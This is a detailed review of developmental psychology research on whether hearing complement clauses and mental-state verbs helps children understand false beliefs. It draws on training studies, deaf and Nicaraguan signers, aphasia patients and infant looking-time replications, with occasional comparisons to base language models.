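If mental-state verbs matter more than clauses, children who hear more of these verbs should come to understand beliefs sooner. In a 2002 study, Ted Ruffman, Lance Slade and Elena Crowe followed 82 mothers and their children for a year. Children whose mothers talked more about mental states later did better on theory-of-mind tasks, even after accounting for the children's earlier scores and language. The children's early scores did not predict how their mothers talked later, so the link doesn't seem to arise simply because mothers talk more about minds to children who already understand them.

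Children whose parents talk more about mental states tend to understand false beliefs better, but the link is modest. Devine and Hughes's *Family Correlates of False Belief Understanding in Early Childhood* (2017) pooled 93 studies of children aged three to seven. Parents' mental-state talk had a correlation of 0.21 with children's false-belief scores, about the same as family income and education (0.18), and the link remained after allowing for the children's verbal ability. The correlation with later scores was 0.29, so parents' talk accounted for about 8% of the variation in those scores, but only six of the 28 datasets on parents' talk had tested children's false-belief understanding more than once.

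Children may inherit their skill at understanding minds from parents who also talk about minds more, in which case the talk itself might do nothing. Devine and Hughes (2019) tested this possibility in *Let's talk* with 117 preschoolers and their parents, most of whom returned about 13 months later. They recorded how often parents mentioned thoughts, desires and feelings while interacting with the child, and how much parents mentioned the child's mental life when describing the child to a researcher. They also gave the parents theory-of-mind tests. The three measures were largely unrelated, and only the parents' talk to the child predicted later false-belief understanding.

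That is decent evidence against the idea that parents' own skill at understanding minds explains the link. But parents and children may share genes for verbal ability, which could make the parents talk more and the children learn faster. Studies of adopted children or twins would test this better. The parents were also unusually well educated (81% had degrees). And the count of mental-state words combined *want* and *happy* with *think* and *know*, so we can't tell from the total whether talk about beliefs accounts for the link.

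A study by Farrant, Maybery and Fletcher (2012), *Language, cognitive flexibility, and explicit false belief understanding*, suggests that parents' words and children's grammar may be parts of the same explanation. According to de Villiers and de Villiers, mothers' mental-state talk affected the 91 typically developing children's understanding of false belief entirely through the children's mastery of complement clauses. Mothers who talked more about minds had children who were better at these clauses, and those children understood false belief better. De Villiers and de Villiers caution that the sample was small for so many variables. Still, it makes sense that a child would learn the grammar of *think* from people who use the word a lot.

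### "I think it's bedtime now"

Hearing *think* a lot may not help if parents rarely use it to talk about beliefs. A mother who says "I think it's bedtime now" is not describing a belief that might be wrong. *Children's understanding of first- and third-person perspectives in complement clauses* (Brandt, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2016) reviews research showing that when English-speaking three- and four-year-olds heard *think*, it expressed certainty more than half the time. Several studies also found that children's false-belief understanding was less strongly linked to parents' talk about their own thoughts than to parents' talk about other people's thoughts, including the child's.

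Brandt and colleagues tested the difference on 64 children aged three and four. Two puppets, a pig and a cow, helped the child find a sticker. Some children heard the puppets speak for themselves, with one saying "I think" the sticker was in one box and the other saying "I know" it was in the other. The rest heard the experimenter report what "the pig thinks" and "the cow knows". A child who understands the verbs should follow the puppet that knows. (Every box turned out to contain a sticker, so nobody went home disappointed.)

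Four-year-olds did better than three-year-olds with "the cow thinks", but not clearly better with "I think". Among the four-year-olds, only understanding of the third-person sentences was correlated with success on false-belief questions, mainly those about the child's own earlier mistakes. This would be weak evidence by itself, because only 16 four-year-olds heard each version. But Boeg Thomsen and colleagues used a version of the same game and also found that understanding third-person sentences predicted later false-belief scores, while understanding first-person sentences did not.

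Children begin to use complement clauses a year or more before they pass false-belief tests. *Acquisition of complementation* (1989) examined recordings of four children and found that they started between the ages of two and three, with *think* and *know* among their most common verbs. If children meant by these sentences what adults mean, they would already have the language they need to represent false beliefs. Diessel and Tomasello (2001) argued from children's recorded speech that the early examples are mostly formulas, such as the hedge "I think", and that real complement clauses, embedded in a full main clause, come much later. De Villiers and de Villiers place the first spontaneous remarks about what a third person thinks at around three to three and a half, which is much closer to the age when children start to pass the tests.

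*Children's Sentential Complement Use Leads the Theory of Mind Development Period* looked for the same pattern in CHILDES, a large archive of transcribed conversations with children. Children's use of complement clauses rose just before the age at which theory of mind typically develops, as the complement hypothesis predicts, and levelled off soon after. But many other abilities also improve just before the age of four, and a trend across an archive can't show that the children who used the clauses early were the ones who understood beliefs early. Parents' speech to children followed a similar curve. Perhaps the children learned from their parents, or the parents adjusted to what their children could follow.

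### Other languages

Researchers have found correlations between children's mastery of complement clauses and their understanding of false belief in several languages besides English, including German, Danish, Mandarin and American Sign Language. In a Dutch study, however, children had to report what different people said had happened, without knowing who was right, and their success did not correlate with their false-belief scores. Practice with complement clauses may help children understand false belief only when the clauses are false, but some of the clauses in Boeg Thomsen and colleagues' test were true, such as those about what Pam saw her father do, and scores on that test did predict false-belief understanding.

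German allows a neater comparison because its speakers can use the same kind of clause after *want* as after *think*, roughly "Mum wants that Andy goes to bed". Josef Perner and colleagues found in 2003 that German children understood these sentences well before the ones with *say* and *think*, and that understanding them had no developmental link with understanding false belief. The form of the clause therefore can't be enough for children to understand false belief. De Villiers would presumably reply that a clause after *want* isn't true or false in the relevant way. That is fair, but it makes the explanation depend partly on the verb rather than on the grammar alone.

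The role of the verb is easier to see in Mandarin, which has a neutral verb for thinking, *juéde*, and another, *yǐwéi*, that means roughly "falsely think". Among Mandarin-speaking children between four and five, understanding sentences with *yǐwéi* predicted false-belief scores, but understanding sentences with *juéde* did not, whether the subject was "I" or someone else. The fact that the subject made no difference fits the explanation of the English results, because, as de Villiers and de Villiers note, Mandarin-speaking parents don't use "I think" as a stock phrase for "maybe" the way English-speaking parents do.

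Guo, Pan and colleagues (2022) also tested children on *yǐwéi* in *Relationship between different types of complement syntax and false belief*. In one item, Xiaohong hears a knock and thinks it is her mother, but a bad man is at the door. Among 30 typically developing children, understanding such sentences predicted success on verbal false-belief tasks, but not on a task in which they arranged pictures into a story about a mistaken character. If *yǐwéi* teaches children what a false belief is, it should also help them with the picture task, though a sample of 30 could easily miss a modest effect.

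The circularity objection also applies to *yǐwéi*, since the correlation could arise because only children who already understand false beliefs can learn the word.

The results for Cantonese are the least favourable to the complement hypothesis. Him Cheung and colleagues found in 2009 that understanding the Cantonese verb for "falsely think" best predicted false-belief scores. Understanding complement clauses after *say*, the verb de Villiers thinks gets children started, did not improve the prediction once they controlled for age, general language and nonverbal intelligence. De Villiers and de Villiers describe a large longitudinal study in Hong Kong in which scores on complement clauses and false belief correlated, but children still did surprisingly badly on the complement test at six. Mastering the clauses did not seem to be a precondition for understanding false beliefs.

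The test may be part of the problem. It was built around English questions and may translate badly into Cantonese, which has almost no surface markers of a complement clause and leaves question words in place instead of moving them to the front. But these findings are still hard to reconcile with the claim that every child needs complement clauses to represent a false belief. They fit better with the weaker claim that children use whatever means their language has for marking that someone's belief may be wrong. English-speaking children may depend more on complement clauses because English has no everyday verb like *yǐwéi*.

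## Experiments that train children in the language of belief

In a training study, researchers randomly assign children to different lessons and compare how much their understanding of belief improves. The main problem with studies that only follow children as they grow up is that those with good grammar may also be ahead in other ways. Random assignment tends to spread such children evenly across the groups. If the groups' experiences then differ only in the sentences they hear, and one group improves more than the others by a larger margin than chance would explain, the sentences are the likely cause.

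Training studies are hard to control. If one group gets lessons and the other gets nothing, a difference between them may show only that three-year-olds benefit from regular attention from a friendly adult. Even a perfect training study can show only that language can improve children's understanding of belief. Outside the experiment, children may usually acquire that understanding some other way.

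### Misreports and trick objects

*Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?* (Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues, 2024) reviews five earlier training studies and reports a new one. The oldest two date from 2003.

In one experiment, Hale and Tager-Flusberg gave English-speaking children aged three and four one of three kinds of training. Some children heard about characters who misreported events, such as a boy who said "I kissed Grover" when he hadn't. Some practised relative clauses, as in "the girl who saw a pink frog". The rest practised false-belief tasks.

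The children who practised false-belief tasks got better at them, as expected. So did the children who heard misreports, but not those who practised relative clauses. The misreports used verbs of saying, not verbs like *think* and *believe*, so the children can't have improved just by learning words for thoughts. This is close to what de Villiers would predict, since she holds that children learn from *say* that a clause can be false. It also counts against the rival idea that practice with any nested sentence is enough. However, *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* cites a correlational study by Smith, Apperly and White that gives this idea some support. In that study, three- and four-year-olds who were better with relative clauses also did better on false-belief tasks.

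The other study, by Lohmann and Tomasello (2003), *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding*, used deceptive objects, such as a sponge that looks like a rock. German children had three training sessions in one of four conditions:

| Objects | What the children heard | Better on false-belief tasks afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Talk about what the object seemed to be and what it was, with complement clauses | Yes, the most |
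| Deceptive | Similar talk without mental-state terms | Yes |
| Not deceptive | Complement clauses | Yes |
| Deceptive | Little more than "Oh! Look!" | No |

Talking about how things can be misleading helped the children, even when the adult never mentioned what anyone thought. Seeing misleading things without talking about them did not help, at least over three sessions. These results support the conversation account about as much as the complement account, and Lohmann and Tomasello concluded that each kind of language contributes independently.

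### Problems with the early experiments

The three later studies had less clear results. Mo and colleagues (2014) trained Mandarin-speaking children and found that, compared with training that used very little language, training with complement clauses after verbs of communication improved false-belief scores, but training with clauses after verbs of thinking did not. The verbs of communication were also more common, so the sentences containing them may just have been easier to follow.

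Gola (2012) compared English sentences about the speaker's own thoughts with sentences about other people's, and only the sentences about other people helped. But each group had only 12 children, and the training about the speaker's thoughts included odd questions for an adult to ask a child, such as "Do I think this is a golf ball?" The children who heard about other people's thoughts also heard a wider variety of sentences.

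San Juan and Astington found that their training had no effect on the answers English-speaking children gave aloud. The training consisted of two sessions of watching videos, which may have been too short or too passive. It did affect where the children looked in anticipation of what a character would do, which was recorded with an eye tracker.

The wording of the tests may explain why these two results differ, and it could explain the earlier successes too. The questions that San Juan and Astington asked aloud contained no complement clauses, but the prompts in the eye-tracking test did, as in "I wonder where" the character "will look first for the cake". The training therefore helped only when the test used the kind of sentence the children had practised. The other four studies all used complement clauses in their false-belief questions. Hale and Tager-Flusberg, for example, asked "What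 did you think was in the box when you first saw it?" After several sessions of practice with complement clauses, a child may follow this question better without knowing any more about beliefs.

Boeg Thomsen and colleagues also found that the control groups in three of the studies had heard complement clauses. Mo and colleagues' control children seem to have heard between 10 and 18. San Juan and Astington's control children heard 12, compared with 24 for the trained children. The German children who were supposed to get conversation without complement clauses apparently heard "Let's hear what he says" 16 times.

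This is less damaging than it sounds to the claim that complement clauses help. If a control group gets some of the treatment, a real effect should be harder to detect, not easier. It does more harm to the claim that conversation works without complement clauses, because the children who supposedly showed this had heard some. (Still, "what he says" doesn't tell a child that anybody said something false, so on de Villiers's account it shouldn't have taught them much.)

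Hale and Tager-Flusberg's complement training contained only two genuine complement clauses. Most of the rest was direct speech, as in "The boy says, 'I kissed Grover.'" Direct speech has the property de Villiers cares about, since the whole sentence can be true when the quoted words are false. But a child can understand it without mastering the grammar of an embedded clause. The study is therefore decent evidence that hearing about false statements helps children understand false beliefs, but weak evidence that learning complement clauses helps them do so.

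None of the five studies measured executive function. In a separate experiment, Benson and colleagues (2013) found that three-year-olds with better executive function learned more, and faster, from false-belief training. When groups are small, chance can easily put more of these quick learners in one group than in another.

### The same games in three wordings

Boeg Thomsen and colleagues, who also ran the six-month study of 45 English children, designed their experiment to avoid these problems. They trained 76 three-year-olds at nurseries and preschools in Lancaster and Manchester, in five sessions over about three weeks.

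All the children played the same games. They saw a bar of soap shaped like a banana, looked through peepholes in books to guess which animal was on the next page, and watched a doll called Matthew hunt for his socks in a doll's house. A puppet or doll guessed along with them. It guessed wrong in half of the scenarios and right in the other half, so that the children wouldn't just learn to expect mistakes.

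The three groups differed only in the wording of certain sentences they heard. One group heard simple clauses, such as "This is a deer." Another heard first-person complement clauses, such as "I say that this is a deer", and the third heard third-person ones, such as "He says that this is a deer." The verbs that introduced the complement clauses also included *think*, *know*, *realise*, *see* and *smell*.

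Before and after the training, the children answered five false-belief questions, none of which contained a complement clause. In one of the later tasks, a child found a spoon in a crayon box, then had to recall what she had expected and predict what someone else would expect. The researchers also measured vocabulary, memory, executive function and existing skill with complement clauses, and controlled for these in the analysis.

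Each question was scored by the change in a child's answer, from −1 (right before training and wrong after it) to 1 (wrong before and right after). Children who heard first-person complement clauses improved more than those who heard simple clauses, by an estimated 0.35 (p = .02). If the wording had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 2% of the time. The estimated advantage for third-person clauses was 0.21 (p = .16), which could easily be chance.

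When the researchers directly compared children trained with "I think" and children trained with "he thinks", the difference was not significant (p = .29), so the study doesn't show which works better for teaching children about belief. In follow-up analyses, first-person clauses helped most when children were still weak on the most common complement clauses, and third-person clauses helped most when they were weak on the rarer ones. Boeg Thomsen and colleagues suggest that each kind may matter at a different stage, though they describe these analyses as exploratory.

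The success of first-person clauses was unexpected, because earlier research had mostly linked false-belief understanding to sentences about other people. The researchers offer two explanations. Adults say "I think" to children far more often than "he thinks", so the children in the first-person group may have kept practising between sessions. And to understand "I think", a child has to track only one point of view besides her own.

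Their results also cast doubt on some of the earlier evidence. Both their own longitudinal study and the one by Brandt and colleagues used the sticker game with the puppets that "think" and "know". Before training, older children in the new study were more likely than younger ones to trust the puppet that said "I think" over the one that said "I know". The researchers speculate that the older children had begun to find "I know" a bit overconfident. If so, children with a more mature understanding of "I think" score lower on the game, which makes it a poor guide to whether such sentences help.

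### How small the gain was

The average score across all three groups rose from 1.97 to 2.29 out of five. In the team's earlier study, which used the same tests, an even higher average was no better than chance. So after the training, the typical child was still far from reliably understanding false beliefs.

The estimate of 0.35 looks a lot bigger, because over five questions it comes to 1.75 extra right answers. But it seems to apply only to a child who scored zero on the complement test beforehand. The advantage shrank by about 0.03 for every point on that test, and the groups averaged between 9 and 10 points out of 32. For a child with an average score, that leaves roughly 0.05 per question, or a quarter of a question out of five. Because the published figures are rounded, the true result of this calculation could be anywhere from nothing to about half a question. (All this assumes that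 the researchers entered the complement scores unadjusted, as the published results suggest.)

Children who hadn't mastered complement clauses gained the most from the first-person training, as we would expect if hearing these clauses is what helps. Among the children trained with complement clauses, those who improved most on the complement test also tended to improve most on false belief (p = .045).

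The researchers describe their evidence for a causal influence as strong, but "moderate" seems closer. They had not registered their analysis in advance, and they again started with many predictors and dropped the weakest one at a time. Missing scores reduced the main analysis from 76 children to 64. According to one of the remaining predictors, children with *worse* working memory gained more from the training. The researchers suggest that such children struggle to learn from complicated everyday situations and so had more to gain from one-to-one sessions. This may be right, but it is easy to come up with such an explanation after seeing the result.

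The experiment also can't separate the effect of the grammar from that of the vocabulary. The children who heard complement clauses also heard *think*, *know* and *realise*, while the simple-clause group didn't hear these words in the matching sentences. All the results are therefore consistent with the view that children learn from the verbs. The studies that trained children with verbs of saying are more useful on this point, despite their other faults.

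### Training autistic and language-impaired children

The largest gains come from research with children who have more trouble than most with beliefs, language, or both. In *The Impact of Grammar on Mentalizing*, Durrleman, Burnel and colleagues (2019) trained 60 French-speaking children who did badly on false-belief tasks. Sixteen were autistic, 20 had developmental language disorder (a persistent difficulty with learning language), and 24 were typically developing. The autistic children were aged five to eleven, while the typically developing children were mostly three or four.

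Half of each group practised complement clauses on a tablet app called DIRE (French for "to say"), which mainly used verbs of communication, in sentences like "The little girl screams that there is a spider in the bathtub." The other half used vocabulary apps on topics such as colours, food and animals. Both halves trained two or three times a week for up to six weeks.

In the complement group, the median score on stories like Maxi's rose from 0.5 to 4 out of 6. Each story ended with a question such as "Where's Bob going to get his ball?", which has no complement clause. The median also rose from 2 to 5 out of 6 on a picture-based test with very little language, similar to the one about the boy who hooks a boot. The vocabulary group learned new words but did not improve significantly on either false-belief test. Complement training added nearly five points out of 12, after adjustment for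 age, nonverbal reasoning and earlier false-belief scores.

The gains on the picture test are hard to explain as better understanding of the questions. Durrleman and colleagues also estimated that about half of the training's effect came through the children's improved skill with false complement clauses. That fits the theory, but the researchers randomly assigned the training but not the skill, so some other kind of progress could have improved both scores.

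In the complement lessons, many of the characters' reports didn't match what the child could see, so the comparison with vocabulary lessons can't show whether the children learned from the clauses or from the many false statements. The gains had mostly lasted when the researchers retested children four to six weeks later. But they retested only the 22 children in the complement group whose scores had risen by at least 10%, so the result doesn't cover the rest of the group.

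The training had no measurable effect on children's scores on a short test of simpler skills. In one item, a child who prefers biscuits has to predict what Theo, who prefers carrots, will eat. The children had averaged almost 5 out of 6 before the training, which left little room for improvement. The test also combined desires with simple differences of belief, so the result is only weak evidence that complement clauses help with false beliefs and not with desires, as the de Villiers theory would suggest.

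A larger study of autistic children gave similar results but is harder to interpret. Durrleman, Bentea and colleagues (2022), in *Training Syntax to Enhance Theory of Mind in Children with ASD*, gave the complement training to 33 autistic children and 20 younger, typically developing ones. Both groups improved on complement clauses and on both kinds of false-belief test, and the autistic children had largely kept their gains when retested four to six weeks later. Autistic children with milder symptoms improved more on the verbal stories, by 39 percentage points compared with 20. But every child received the same training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tests.

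Durrleman and colleagues also report gains after similar training in 30 children with developmental language disorder and 21 deaf or hard-of-hearing children. They hope that such gains will make social life easier for autistic children, but leave for future studies the question of whether parents notice any change at home. Better scores do not necessarily lead to kinder behaviour, and in another experiment theory-of-mind training led children to lie.

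### Reading at home

De Villiers and colleagues (2026) moved the training from the laboratory to the home. Over eight weeks, parents of 26 French-speaking children, 12 of them autistic, read specially designed books with them. One book contained false complement clauses and the other contained relative clauses. The children were between almost three and ten years old, and none had yet mastered complement clauses or false beliefs.

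The study used a crossover design, in which every child gets both treatments and the order varies. Some families started with the complement book and others with the relative-clause book, and the researchers tested the children at the start, at the changeover and at the end. This let them compare each child with herself, which is useful when a small sample includes children of such different ages and abilities. Varying the order also helps separate the effect of a book from the effect of being a few weeks older.

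Both autistic and typically developing children improved on false-belief tasks after the complement book, and neither group improved after the relative-clause book. The relative-clause book is a better comparison than vocabulary lessons, because both books involved a parent, a story and complicated sentences. The result also agrees with what Hale and Tager-Flusberg found about relative clauses.

Crossover designs have a weakness when the treatment is a lesson, because children don't unlearn it when they switch conditions. A child who had already improved with the complement book had less room to improve with the other one. The books may also have differed in more than grammar. A story full of false complement clauses is about people who say or believe false things, and a child might learn from the plot.

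### Sentences and the events they describe

Language probably helps children learn about minds. Children have improved after training on complement clauses in English, German, Mandarin and French, including on some tests that contained no such clauses or needed hardly any language. It is less clear that the clauses themselves caused the improvement, because the training usually also included mental-state verbs, false statements or both.

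The benefit of complement training seems to depend heavily on what the control group did. The advantage was nearly five points out of 12 over children who learned vocabulary, but perhaps a fraction of a question out of five, for an average child, over children who watched the same mistakes and heard about them in simpler sentences. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the children, tests and amount of training also differed. Still, it's plausible that much of the larger gain came from seeing people get things wrong while an adult or an app talked about it, and that the complement grammar added a little more.

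No group of children in these studies had to learn from sentences alone, as a base model does. The children could see the soap that looked like a banana, the empty place where Matthew thought his socks were, or a cartoon of what had really happened. Even Lohmann and Tomasello's complement group, which had no deceptive objects, could look at ordinary objects while the adult talked about them. The children in the home-reading study came closest to learning from text, but they had a parent beside them to talk to.

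## People with delayed, limited or damaged language

Most of the children in the training studies already had a good deal of language, and many would probably have come to understand beliefs without the training. To find out whether people need language to understand beliefs, researchers have studied people who acquired language late, had very little of it, or lost it as adults.

People might need language only to acquire an understanding of belief, or they might need it every time they work out what somebody believes. Studies of deaf children provide evidence mainly about acquiring this understanding, and studies of adults with brain damage mainly about using it.

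### Deaf children with hearing parents

Some 90–95% of deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language. Few of these parents ever become fluent in one, according to Gagne and Coppola (2017) in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*. Their children typically learn to sign at school, so researchers call them late signers. The other 5–10% of deaf children have deaf parents who sign, and most of them grow up as native signers. Unlike native signers, late signers miss years of ordinary family conversation.

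In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave the Sally task to 26 deaf Australian children with an average age of ten and a half. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reports that only 35% passed both versions, even though an interpreter signed and spoke the story and the experimenters acted it out with toys. Two of the 26 had deaf parents who signed, and both did well.

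Peterson and Siegal then compared larger groups on three false-belief tasks:

| Group | Number of children | Average age | Tasks passed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native signers | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |
| Deaf children who used speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Autistic children | 22 | 9 years 6 months | 1.59 |
| Late signers | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |

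The deaf children who used speech had less severe hearing loss than the signers, so they had probably heard more of what their families said. The late signers did much worse than the native signers, although teachers rated the two groups' current language about equally. This suggests that the late signers had missed something when they were younger and that signing well at nine hadn't yet made up for it. But the teachers only gave marks from one to five, which could easily hide differences in fluency.

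Other researchers, including Brenda Schick and colleagues in 2007, have confirmed that deaf children do well on these tasks if they have had skilled signers at home from birth.

Woolfe, Want and Siegal, in *Signposts to Development*, tested whether late signers understood beliefs but not the questions, using "thought pictures", which require very little language. In two studies, with 100 and 39 participants, late signers did worse than native signers, even after taking account of syntax, spatial ability and executive function. De Villiers and de Villiers describe similar results for deaf children who had hearing parents and were learning to speak. The children's understanding of false belief was delayed along with their language, and their vocabulary and grasp of complement clauses both predicted their scores on tests with almost no language. De Villiers and de Villiers conclude that children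 need language to develop the reasoning, and not just to follow the test.

Pluta and colleagues tested children with cochlear implants, surgically implanted devices that stimulate the auditory nerve. The children watched short cartoons about a toy that moves from one box to another, and answered by touching a box on a screen. When the character had a false belief, four- and five-year-olds with implants averaged 0.88 correct answers out of 4, compared with 2.09 for hearing children. The two grods did about equally well when the character had a true belief, so the children with implants seem to have understood the task. At ages six to eight, the false-belief scores were 2.08 and 3.00. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and Pluta and colleagues concluded that children with implants eventually catch up, but a gap of almost a point out of four suggests that they hadn't caught up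 by that age.

Early signing may not be enough if children can't sign at school. Meristo and colleagues tested 61 deaf children aged 7 to 16 in Estonia and Sweden on eight tasks about beliefs, emotions and social blunders. Native signers at bilingual schools, which used a sign language as well as speech, scored 82%, the same as hearing children. Native signers at schools that relied on speech and lipreading scored 56%, no better than late signers. The two groups of native signers had only 11 and 13 children, who weren't randomly assigned to schools, so something other than language could explain the difference. Still, the result suggests that language exposure after the first few years may also matter.

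All these comparisons could mislead in at least two ways. First, language may help with false-belief tasks partly by improving self-control and memory. Native signers do as well as hearing children on tests of executive function, while other deaf children often do worse. Second, whatever caused some children's deafness may also have affected their brains. A study of blind children found delays in theory of mind only in those whose blindness had a neural cause, such as damage to the optic tract, and not in those with a problem in the eyeball itself. Meristo and Surian point out that nobody has made the same comparison with deaf children. The results from native signers don't rule out this second explanation, because deafness that runs in families may have different causes from deafness that doesn't.

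It is also unclear how much these children fail to understand. Peterson and Wellman found that deaf children aged 5 to 12 with hearing parents failed the standard tasks but could explain well why characters with false beliefs acted as they did. Explaining a mistake after it happens may be easier than predicting it.

### Nicaragua's new sign language

Deaf people in Nicaragua grew up with a language that was still developing. Until the late 1970s, most had no contact with one another and communicated with their families through gestures that each household made up. When a school in Managua brought deaf pupils together, they created a simple sign language. Younger children who arrived in the 1980s and 1990s turned this into a full language with much richer grammar and vocabulary, including signs for *think* and *know*.

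This left the school's first pupils, by then adults, with a poorer language than the teenagers who came after them. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared the two cohorts. They counted the mental-state signs each cohort used to describe short videos about people's mental states, and gave both a false-belief test in pictures. In the test, as Scientific American described it, two boys playing in a room put a toy under a bed. One boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. The participant then chooses one of two pictures to finish the story.

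The older signers used few mental-state signs and, despite a lifetime of dealing with other people, failed a test that most hearing five-year-olds pass. *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* (Tager-Flusberg, 2011) reports that everyone who passed was in the younger cohort and used signs for mental states, particularly verbs like *think* and *know*.

When Pyers and Senghas retested most of the signers two years later, many of the older ones had learned signs for mental states, apparently from the younger ones. Those whose language had developed also did better on the false-belief test. According to Tager-Flusberg, those who had learned to talk about mental states could now pass it.

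This is some of the best evidence that language helps people acquire an understanding of belief. A four-year-old could improve over two years because her brain is maturing, but that explanation is much less plausible for an adult, and these adults had already had plenty of social experience. Tager-Flusberg calls the result conclusive about the causal role of language, which seems a bit strong for a small study without random assignment, in which people took a similar test twice. The study also can't show which part of language made the difference. The results fit the idea that verbs like *think* are responsible, but adults who learn such verbs from younger friends presumably also have more conversations about what people think.

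If there is a critical age for learning to understand beliefs, it can't be very strict. Morgan and Kegl tested 22 other Nicaraguan signers with pictures like the one of the boy who hooks a boot. Ten of the 11 who had started signing before the age of ten passed, compared with four of the 11 who had started after twelve. All 22 got the true-belief versions right. When retelling a silent cartoon, the late starters talked about mental states but often left out deception and characters' ignorance. Late signers can also improve with teaching. Wellman and Peterson spent six weeks using thought bubbles to teach deaf children aged 5 to 13. The children's average score on false-belief tasks rose from 1.15 to 2.08 out of 3, while the control groups hardly improved.

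### Adults who never joined a signing community

Some deaf Nicaraguans never reached a school or met other signers, and still communicate through the gestures they developed at home. Gagne and Coppola compared four of these "homesigners", aged 26 to 35, with six signers from the older cohort and up to eight hearing Spanish speakers. They included the Spanish speakers to separate the effects of language from those of schooling, since both this group and the homesigners had spent less than a year in school on average.

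The homesigners did as well as both other groups on several tasks about points of view. In one, the experimenter held up a card with a cat on one side and a cap on the other, and the participant had to say which picture the experimenter could see. The homesigners also passed a "false photograph" task, in which a photograph no longer matches the scene and the participant has to recall what it shows. But they did worse than both comparison groups on false-belief tasks, even though Gagne and Coppola had kept the language in these to a minimum. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports that nearly everyone passed the photograph task regardless of their language experience, while success on false-belief tasks depended on it.

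The photograph task shows that the homesigners could follow a test of this general kind and keep an outdated scene in mind. But an old photograph correctly shows what was in front of the camera at the time, whereas a false belief is wrong about the present.

Four people is a tiny sample, and some of the Spanish speakers also failed the false-belief tasks, even though they had had a full language all their lives. This may be because they weren't used to tests. But neither group had much schooling, so a lack of it can't easily explain why the homesigners did worse than the Spanish speakers.

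Homesigners have spent decades watching people with hardly any conventional language, which is almost the reverse of a base model, which has had an enormous amount of language and has never watched anybody. The homesigners' results suggest that watching people isn't enough to do well on these tests, but they don't show whether language alone would be enough.

They also leave unclear what failing these tests means in everyday life. Tager-Flusberg thinks the older signers' difficulties must have made it hard for them to predict what people would do, gossip, or follow a film. But Gagne and Coppola describe homesigners, who have even less language, as sociable and on good terms with family, friends and neighbours. Homesigners' gestures also have some of the structure of a language, so even homesigners don't show what a mind is like without any language.

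### Adults who lose their grammar

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man whose aphasia had severely damaged his grammar, but who still passed tests of false belief. If Hinzen's more radical version of the complement-clause hypothesis is right, people rely on grammar every time they think about a false belief, and the man should have failed.

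*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that the patients in case studies of this type had mostly lost grammar but could still understand single words, and may still have been able to talk to themselves silently. People with a more basic loss, who can't produce meaningful language or match a word to a picture, do worse at reasoning. This is a good objection to the claim that thought in general doesn't need language. It gives less support to the claim that people need complement clauses to think about beliefs, because patients who have lost most of their grammar but kept their words are the right people to test that claim on.

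*Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* presents evidence on the other side. The study tested 14 people with a degenerative disease that gradually damages speech and grammar. They watched videos without words and judged whether the ending fitted the story. They were less accurate than healthy people when a character had a false belief, and the best predictor of their scores was how well they could repeat simple and complicated sentences. Executive function came next. However, a degenerative disease rarely stops at grammar. People in whom it is more advanced may do worse on both tests without either problem causing the other. There are many possible reasons for failing a false-belief test, so one person who passes without grammar tells us more than 14 who struggle. (It would be better to have several such people, of course.)

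Brain imaging also suggests that adults use different systems for language and for thinking about minds. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* reports brain scans of 43 people as they listened to stories and dialogues about people's thoughts and feelings, watched silent animations and films about them, or listened to a factual text that wasn't about minds. The researchers measured how closely each person's brain activity rose and fell with other people's. A region that responds to what happens in a film should show a similar pattern of activity over time in everyone who watches the film.

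Activity in the brain regions associated with theory of mind closely tracked the material about mental states, whether or not it used words, and only weakly tracked the factual text. Activity in the language regions tracked material with words more closely than material without them. Cory Shain and colleagues have also found that the language regions don't respond to reasoning about beliefs as such.

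The man with aphasia and the people in the scanner had all had normal language for many years, so their results can't show that anyone could acquire an understanding of belief without it. Whether adults need language to use that understanding once they have it is a separate question, which the studies of deaf children and Nicaraguan signers can't settle. The simplest way to reconcile the two sets of results is that language helps people develop an understanding of belief, which they can then use without language.

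"Helps to build" is vague, though. Meristo and Surian describe a constructivist account, in which children form the concept of a belief through conversation, and a "practice" account, in which children already have the concept and conversation gives them practice in noticing what people have seen, remembering it and using it to predict what they will do. A late signer would struggle with Maxi's chocolate on either account, so the clearest way to tell the accounts apart would be to test people who haven't had time to learn much language.

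### What infants expect

*Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes a 2005 study in which Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested 15-month-old infants. The infants saw a toy move to a new hiding place while an actor was away. They then looked longer if she searched in the new place than if she searched where she had left the toy. Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them, so Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that these infants expected the actor to act on her false belief.

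Another method is to record where children look just before someone acts. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported in 2007 that 25-month-olds looked towards the place where a person with a false belief would search. If findings like these are right, children can track false beliefs well before they can use a sentence such as "She thinks it's in the box", so the ability can't come from language.

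Many attempts to repeat the findings have failed. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, could not reproduce the 2007 result in 48 two- to three-year-olds or in another 78 children aged 25 months, though a related result did hold up in adults. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tried again with 160 toddlers, using the original videos and involving two of the original authors. Only about half the toddlers looked where the person was about to reach, as we would expect if they were guessing between two places, even when they could predict the reach without thinking about beliefs.

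*Longer looking to agent with false belief at 7 but not 6* (Hirshkowitz and Rutherford, 2021) found signs that seven-month-olds, though not six-month-olds, distinguish a character with a false belief from one with a true belief. But in 2018, Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy surveyed 65 published and unpublished studies and counted more failed or partial replications than successful ones.

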